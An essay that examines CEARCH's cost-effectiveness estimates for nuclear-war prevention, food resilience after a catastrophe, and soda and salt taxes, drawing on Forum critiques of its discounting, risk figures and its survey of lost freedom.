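People who agree on the odds can still disagree about whose lives to include. In a comment on the abolition report, a user called Ben told Tan that CEARCH was not really calculating cost-effectiveness, because almost all the effects of distributing malaria nets or preventing a nuclear war fall on people in the future. Tan answered that an analyst can estimate the reasonably predictable effects and treat the rest as equally likely to be good or bad. Ben disagreed, since people do know something about the future, and suggested modelling population change as a start. The arsenal report did include population growth and ageing, but this addressed only a small part of his objection.

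CEARCH takes what it calls a person-affecting view. It counts everyone who will exist anyway, including people not yet born, but leaves out those who would exist only because of the intervention. On the totalist view, which counts them too, Tan estimated that averting one death leads to 6.4 lives through children and later descendants. Counting these lives does little to help the nuclear campaign in a comparison with malaria nets, because a child saved from malaria has descendants too. Tan noted that people saved today would probably have more descendants than people saved from a war a century from now, since birth rates are higher now. Counting descendants could therefore lower the nuclear multiple.

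Denkenberger thought CEARCH's figure of 6.4 was far too small because it assumed that the risk of extinction stays constant forever. Many people expect the risk to drop sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries and settles other star systems. To illustrate, he suggested that a 1% chance of settling the galaxy for a billion years would mean about 10^33 expected future lives. On that view, the main reason to prevent nuclear war is the small chance that it ends humanity, and malaria nets are hardly a useful comparison.

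Tan replied that he had tested declining discount rates and they made little difference, partly because CEARCH also applies a constant discount for general uncertainty. His reply describes the model correctly but doesn't answer Denkenberger's point. With a steady population, a discount of 0.1% a year makes the entire future worth at most about 1,000 years like the present one, and CEARCH's model has the population shrinking by 0.76% a year after 2100. The model therefore rules out the expansion Denkenberger had in mind. Tan justified the uncertainty discount by saying that benefits might stop for unforeseeable reasons, which is a sensible reason to discount the effects of a treaty but a weaker one for discounting the survival of humanity.

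The long-run case also depends on whether the population recovers after a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in a 2025 chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, compared extinction with a disaster that kills 10% of people. If the population later recovers, less than 10% of all future lives are lost, so extinction eliminates more than ten times as many future lives as the disaster. If it never recovers, 10% of future lives are lost too, and preventing extinction no longer has special priority. They found that recovery is not guaranteed in standard population models, especially if the disaster destroys buildings, machines and natural resources in the same proportion as people.

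In a later comment, Tan also doubted recovery, citing a review by his CEARCH colleague Stan Pinsent, and concluded that this makes reducing extinction risk less valuable. The same doubt supports his claim that the 6.4 applies to every cause, because if lost population never comes back, a death from malaria and a death from famine after a nuclear war both permanently remove a line of descendants.

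Tan left AI out of the extinction discount because he thought forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive were more precise than forecasts of whether it would threaten human survival. Adding a 10% risk per century would have lowered the estimate by only a few percent, since the chance of the treaty collapsing is much larger. CEARCH's list of results has no estimate for AI policy.

### Food after a catastrophe

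CEARCH moved on from preventing nuclear war to helping people survive its effects. Pinsent (2024), in *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, estimated that a USD 1 million campaign to get governments to prepare for global crop failures would avert 6,000 deaths on average. This works out at 24,000 DALYs averted per USD 100,000, or about 30 times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness. Governments would plan to feed people with crops now grown for animals, cut waste and keep food trade going. Pinsent put the chance that land would cool by at least 1°C at about 1 in 400 a year, mainly because of large volcanic eruptions.

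This estimate is easier to compare with malaria nets than the one for arsenals, because volcanic cooling has a geological record and the campaign needs to persuade only one government instead of three rival ones. Experts on catastrophic risk gave a two-person team a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy breakthrough in one country over five years. That figure is still a guess, and Pinsent conceded that it is probably optimistic because people tend to overrate work in their own field.

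The report also weakens the case for the arsenal estimate. In Pinsent's model, three-quarters of nuclear wars with more than 100 detonations cool the land by no more than about 0.66°C, although the figure rises to 3°C under more pessimistic assumptions about soot. Famine accounted for 97% of the deaths in Tan's average nuclear war, so without any famine the multiple of 5,000 would fall below 200.

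CEARCH put the chance of nuclear war at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% per century. A commenter called Geoffrey found this much lower than other credible estimates. ALLFED also thought it too low and pointed to published work suggesting a risk of up to 1% a year. Grilo explained that CEARCH's figure referred to a war with at least 100 detonations involving the United States, Russia or China, while the 1% referred to the launch of a nuclear weapon, which need not escalate that far. Geoffrey still thought CEARCH's estimate was too low.

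The definition explains part of the gap, but Pinsent's figure was also only a third of the Metaculus forecast for a war with 100 or more detonations. He attributed this to the forecast including wars between India and Pakistan, which most of the experts he consulted considered one of the main threats. CEARCH's own estimates had also changed considerably, since Tan's 2023 estimate of 0.6% a year would mean about a 45% chance per century, though the two estimates used different definitions.

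ALLFED argued that Pinsent had undervalued research compared with lobbying. It had a stake in this, since it does such research and Pinsent had named it as a group that donors could fund. Pinsent replied that lobbying should be based on research, but that for now extra money would do more good if spent on lobbying.

Grilo thought the multiple should be about 4, not 30. One of his adjustments drew on the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, which cooled farmland by about 1°C. He estimated that it killed about 0.2% of Europe's population, even after a large allowance for unrecorded deaths, whereas he took Pinsent's model to imply about 3%. Pinsent answered that few people in 1815 depended on imported food, while export bans today could cause starvation in countries that rely on imports. Another of Grilo's adjustments assumed that food security would improve faster, so the campaign's benefits would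 fade sooner.

Together these two adjustments would reduce the multiple to about 12. Grilo then divided by three, which gave 4, because the estimate had already fallen by about 90% while he was reviewing it and he thought it would probably fall further. That expectation is reasonable, given what happened to CEARCH's other estimates, but the size of the cut is a guess.

Donors have not acted on even the more modest estimate. Tan reported in May 2025 that CEARCH had finished evaluating proposals from ALLFED and other policy groups earlier that year and had recommended grants to donors interested in global catastrophes. There had been "no concrete interest so far," and CEARCH had not moved any money to the area.

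## Did the reports count the harm to the people taxed?

A tax on soda and salty food takes away some of the enjoyment people get from them, a harm that doesn't arise with nuclear arsenals. The same law causes both this harm and the health benefit, so a cheaper campaign produces more of each per dollar. If the harm is larger than the benefit, a cheaper campaign therefore does more net harm per dollar.

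In the first salt report, from November 2022, Tan counted neither lost freedom nor lost pleasure. He wrote that reduced freedom "typically ends up as a rounding error" in such models, except where a government bans a product outright. He assumed people would lose no pleasure because those who eat less salt become more sensitive to it. A commenter, Lakin, thought taxation was coercive and disliked the idea of anyone deciding what is best for someone else. Tan replied that his quick calculations for tobacco and alcohol had favoured heavy taxes but not bans.

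In a January 2023 comment on the first soda report, MathiasKB raised the more general worry that harmful government policies tend to have a benefit that is easy to measure and a larger downside that is not. For example, laws that make it expensive to fire workers also make employers more cautious and discriminatory when hiring. Soda taxes seemed to MathiasKB to fit this pattern, so analysts might be "getting mugged by what is measurable." Tan agreed that lost freedom was the main hard-to-measure downside. He promised to look at it in the intermediate report and saw a case for paying for a survey at the deep stage.

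CEARCH dismissed the problem in its intermediate reports. It concluded that objections to the soda policies based on freedom and pleasure "are not sustained", and used the same words about salt. CEARCH had published both reports by late April 2023 and did not start surveying people about the question until the end of May.

### Taste, choice and sweat

Henry, commenting on the intermediate salt report, objected that doctors already tell most people with high blood pressure to eat less salt, and many carry on because they like it. Henry thought that taxing them would cause resentment and distrust of government, and that the harm from a campaign might outweigh its small chance of success. Tan cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), which found that manufacturers can cut the salt in food substantially without putting consumers off. If manufacturers do this gradually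 over a few months, consumers' tastes adjust and they don't notice.

That answer is good for reformulated bread or soup. It is weaker for a tax, which works by making people notice the price, and weaker still for soda, because in the model people buy less of a drink that tastes the same as before.

Another commenter thought that eating less sodium would physically harm people, especially manual labourers in hot countries. Sweat contains about 1 gram of sodium per litre, and people who sweat heavily without replacing that sodium become lethargic. The commenter considered the research poor because most studies measure sodium in urine, a measure that exercise distorts, and few look for harms unrelated to blood pressure.

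Tan replied with meta-analyses. In one, eating less sodium lowered systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 3.39 points. In another, each 10-point fall cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 20% and deaths by 13%. A third found that 93% of the sodium people eat leaves the body in urine, suggesting that little is lost in sweat. One objection in a follow-up comment was that the second analysis covered blood-pressure drugs, so its results may not carry over to a population whose blood pressure is mostly normal. The comment also cited a 2016 review of 14 meta-analyses on cutting sodium, of which five were in favour, three against and six inconclusive.

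None of this evidence tests the claim about labourers. The 93% is an average, and someone who sweats three litres a day would lose about 3 grams of sodium by the commenter's figure. But the policies in CEARCH's deep report would cut intake by only 414 milligrams a day, less than the amount in half a litre of sweat, and people who crave more salt can add it at the table. Stan Pinsent pointed out in February 2023 that British consumers add only about 15% of their salt themselves, since the rest is already in the food they buy. The harm is probably small for most people, though nobody in the exchange cited a trial that had measured it.

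### Sixteen answers

In *CEARCH Moral Weights Survey*, Tan (2023) asked Forum readers how much they would mind losing salty food and sugary drinks. CEARCH used the answers of 16 people, most of them recruited through the Forum, and measured the loss in two ways.

The first was a chain of comparisons. Respondents said how bad life imprisonment is compared with death, how bad a life without tasty food is compared with prison, and how bad a life without sugary drinks is compared with one without tasty food. CEARCH multiplied the answers, so someone who answered 50%, 10% and 1% would value sugary drinks at 0.05% of a life. Dzoldzaya, a reader, warned before the results came in that the form's example percentages, which ran from 0.1% to 100%, would nudge people towards low answers. Many people think life in prison is worse than death, and the form did not make clear that they could answer more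 than 100%.

For the second measure, respondents said what share of a year's income they would give up to be exempt from a one-year ban on sugary drinks. CEARCH converted that share into DALYs.

The two methods gave very different results. Daniel Filan, who went through the survey spreadsheet in October 2023, calculated a loss of 0.016 DALYs per person per year from the chain and 0.0012 from the income question. CEARCH gave the income question ten times the weight because its answers varied only a tenth as much. Filan objected that they varied less only because they were smaller. The chained answers were slightly more consistent relative to their size. Filan thought that equal weights would roughly triple the estimated loss, and that the large gap between the two results might mean the methods were measuring different things.

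Tan at first defended the weighting by arguing that the average of a more variable set of answers is probably further from the truth. That is right when two methods measure the same quantity on the same scale, but the results of these two differed by a factor of 13.

### More harm than good?

CEARCH's combined figure for a complete ban was about 0.001 DALYs per person per year, or roughly nine hours of healthy life. CEARCH reduced this figure because a tax is milder than a ban, and again because it assumed that the last few drinks a person can afford add little freedom. It then multiplied the result by the population of an average country and divided by the world's entire diabetes burden, which gave a deduction of 0.001%.

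Filan pointed out that the last step used the wrong comparison. A tax in one country prevents only a tiny part of the world's diabetes, and CEARCH should have divided the lost freedom by that part. If one country gave up sugary drinks completely, 0.02% of global diabetes would disappear. CEARCH expected the tax to cut consumption by only 12%, so the divisor should be 12% of 0.02%, which gives a deduction of about 40%. Filan had first suggested dividing by the full 0.02%, which would make the deduction 5%.

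Filan then did a simpler calculation for a worldwide ban on sugary drinks. Type 2 diabetes causes about 90 million DALYs a year. If sugary drinks cause 5% of that, a ban would avert 4.5 million DALYs, or about 0.0006 for each of the world's 8 billion people. The survey's estimate of the lost freedom was higher, at 0.001 DALYs per person, so on these figures a ban would do more harm than good.

MHR, another commenter, checked this using CEARCH's own figure for the effect on diabetes. Multiplying 0.02% by 193 countries gives 3.86%, so a worldwide ban would prevent about one case of diabetes in 26. Each year, that would save about 3.5 million DALYs, but the lost freedom would make everyone's life a thousandth worse, a total loss of 8.1 million DALYs.

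Tan told Filan that the adjustment was "almost certainly a mistake we made" and promised to redo it. But he doubted that soda could be worth more than the health of so many people. He also pointed out that the calculation left out heart disease, the economic gains, and the choice of countries where a tax would do the most good.

The first two of these greatly increase the benefit. CEARCH valued the economic burden of diabetes at about 40 million DALYs a year, on top of the 90 million in lost health. It also estimated that a soda tax's effect on heart disease adds 200% to the benefit. It deducted 5% for delay and 30% because some people would switch to alcohol, a risk that a commenter called Ramiro had raised about the intermediate report. Together, these adjustments raise Filan's 4.5 million DALYs to about 17 million and MHR's 3.5 million to about 13 million. A ban would then do more good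 than harm, but the lost freedom would still cancel about half of the benefit.

The health gain is also uncertain. In June 2023, Vasco Grilo cited a review that adjusted for body fat and found that a daily sugary drink was associated with 13% more type 2 diabetes, and a daily diet drink with 8% more. Diet drinks contain no sugar, so Grilo suspected that other habits, such as eating more fat, explained much of the link. Tan answered that the difference of five percentage points still made sugar a significant risk, and that short randomised trials had shown how it causes insulin resistance. If sugar caused only those five points, its effect on diabetes would be less than half what the 13% suggests.

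The survey is too small to settle the question. The income question gave a loss of 0.0012 DALYs with a standard error of 0.0009, so a different 16 respondents could easily have produced a figure below Filan's 0.0006 or one several times higher. Filan and MHR showed that CEARCH could not justify calling the loss insignificant from its own numbers, though they did not prove that soda taxes are harmful.

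### The revised calculation

Tan posted a tentative revision on 8 October 2023, the day after Filan's first comments. It was based on three assumptions, each of which reduced the estimated loss.

The first change was to how CEARCH averaged the respondents' answers. Four of the 16 had put the value of sugary drinks at zero, which makes an ordinary geometric mean zero. Tan therefore took the geometric mean of the other answers and averaged the result with the zeros. This lowered the estimated loss from 0.001 to 0.0002 DALYs.

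Filan replied with the example of a decision that makes one friend's life 50% worse and another's 0.005% worse. The geometric mean is 0.5%, which badly understates the harm to the first friend. MHR also preferred the arithmetic mean, because people differ in how much they like soda, so the answers are not just noisy estimates of one true value. Tan conceded that both were probably right, and he later drew the same distinction in the dispute over nuclear advocacy.

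Larks showed the next day that the mixed average could also move in the wrong direction. If the four people who answered zero had each given a tiny positive number instead, the harm would be slightly greater, but their answers would now enter the geometric mean and lower it. For example, if the other twelve answers have a geometric mean of 0.00027, Tan's rule gives a loss of 0.0002. Replacing each zero with one ten-billionth lowers the result to about 0.000007, a fall of 97%. Larks calculated a fall of 96% from the real answers.

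Larks also complained that CEARCH had not tried to find the people whom the policy would affect most. Larks noted that one respondent's answers implied a ban would make life 2% worse, yet that person would not pay a dollar to avoid it. CEARCH also had so many ways to combine so few answers that, to Larks, the formula looked chosen for its result. But Larks began by thanking Tan for trying to estimate the loss at all, and thought it reflected "very poorly" on other EA researchers that they did not.

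The second assumption concerned the diminishing returns to freedom that CEARCH had already allowed for in the original calculation. Tan explained that he took freedom of choice to rise with the number of drinks a person can afford, raised to the power of 0.1:

freedom = (drinks affordable)^0.1

A 20% price rise means the same money buys 17% fewer drinks, or 83% of the original amount. Since 0.83^0.1 is about 0.98, the tax removes about 2% of the freedom that a ban would remove. Filan saw no justification for this curve, which makes the tax one fiftieth as bad as a ban, and thought one fifth was more reasonable. MHR noted that the curve would leave people with 80% of their freedom after a 90% cut in what they could drink.

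The third assumption divided the loss by another ten, apparently because people can switch to diet drinks. But Filan pointed out that the survey had told respondents diet drinks would still be available, so their answers already allowed for switching.

CEARCH later thanked the commenters, said it had updated its analysis, and put the loss at 0.5% of the benefit. The August 2025 text gives 0.4% without explanation, but Tan's tentative assumptions come very close to the earlier figure. The lost freedom is 0.0002 × 0.018 × 0.1, or 3.6 × 10^-7 DALYs per person per year. The benefit is a 12% fall in consumption, times 3.86% of diabetes, times a health and economic burden of 130 million DALYs, divided among 8.1 billion people, or 7.4 × 10^-5. The loss is therefore 0.5% of the benefit. The 2025 inputs give about 0.7%, which is fairly close to 0.4% given how much CEARCH rounds. CEARCH therefore probably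 kept all three assumptions, including the average that Tan had conceded was wrong.

Replacing them one at a time gives very different answers. The last column includes CEARCH's adjustments for heart disease, alcohol and delay.

| Assumptions | Loss as a share of the diabetes benefit | Loss as a share of the wider benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's tentative revision | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| No extra discount for diet drinks | 5% | 2% |
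| Also an arithmetic mean of the answers | 24% | 9% |
| Also a tax that is one fifth as bad as a ban | 270% | 100% |

The last row matters most, and it depends largely on whether an analyst counts the tax that drinkers pay as a loss to them. Suppose demand for soda follows a straight line and the tax cuts purchases by 12%. People give up the drinks they value least, so they lose about 1.4% of what they would lose under a ban. But they also pay more for the drinks they still buy, and counting that money raises the loss to about 23%. Tan's one fiftieth is close to the first figure, and Filan's one fifth is close to the second.

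Ian Turner had asked about this money two days before Tan's revision. Tan replied that CEARCH treated the tax as a transfer from drinkers to the government, so it cancelled out. He admitted that this was not quite accurate, because the tax falls disproportionately on the poor, but he expected the poor to gain most from better health too. If governments spend the money about as usefully as the drinkers would have, one fiftieth is defensible, even though the curve behind it is arbitrary. The other two assumptions are much harder to defend. Without those two, the deduction is between 9% and 24%, which would lower the soda multiple noticeably but leave it well above CEARCH's threshold.

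### Who should judge the loss?

Filan also questioned Tan's starting point, arguing that diabetes mainly harms the person who has it and that Americans broadly know sugary drinks are unhealthy. If they drink them anyway, they presumably think the pleasure is worth the risk. Tan replied that people give too little weight to their own future, rarely think about daily choices and don't know the size of the risk. Filan answered that people can also make the opposite mistakes. Both people Filan had asked thought sugary drinks caused more diabetes than CEARCH's figures suggest.

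In 2026, Kristof Redei, who writes about harm reduction (making drug use safer instead of trying to stop it), argued that health analysts should start from a presumption in favour of autonomy. Analysts often don't share the tastes that a policy restricts, so they tend to undervalue them. Most people don't recalculate the costs and benefits of lying each time a lie looks useful, because they know how easily they can talk themselves into it. Redei thought restrictions on what people eat and drink call for the same caution, with the least intrusive policy as the default and a stronger justification for each more coercive step.

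Among Redei's examples, GiveWell deducted a "fairly subjective" 10% for lost enjoyment for an alcohol policy grant, and CEARCH deducted 8% for lost freedom in its salt research. CEARCH's deduction for soda is about a twentieth of the one for salt.

Tan opposed a special presumption in favor of freedom because it would rank freedom above life and health. He argued that most people would choose prison over execution, and that people in poorer countries care more about their families' health and income than about abstract freedom. Another commenter replied that this proves little about soda, since a government needs a tax only because people's actual choices differ from the ones it wants. Tan answered that he meant people's fundamental values, which their everyday choices may not serve. He agreed that coercion needs a strong justification but thought saving lives was one, and he noted that people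 can still buy a taxed product.

Redei's rule might not favour the policies people mind least. A salt tax leaves the saltier soup on the shelf at a higher price, while compulsory reformulation removes it. Reformulation is therefore more coercive, even though Tan's evidence suggests most people would never notice it.

Redei had also called CEARCH's reasoning circular. CEARCH had surveyed EAs, decided that they were unusually libertarian because they were educated, and given less weight to their concern for freedom. Tan replied that the adjustment was necessary because CEARCH wanted to know how much the average person values freedom, and research links education to libertarian values. Redei accepted this, apologised and corrected the post in July 2026.

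Tan was right that correcting for an unrepresentative sample is not circular, but it is unclear which way the correction should go. When Tan made the same argument about soda in 2023, Filan looked for polls on soda taxes and found two, which showed either no significant differences between groups or more opposition among Republicans than among Democrats. Most American EAs are Democrats, so the survey may have understated how much people dislike the tax. The research on education concerns freedom in general, while the survey asked about sugary drinks, and a person can value freedom highly without drinking soda. A quarter of the respondents said that losing sugary drinks would not make them any worse off. CEARCH did not survey people in the countries where it would fund a campaign, and lowering the average further makes sense only if they care even less about soda than the respondents did.
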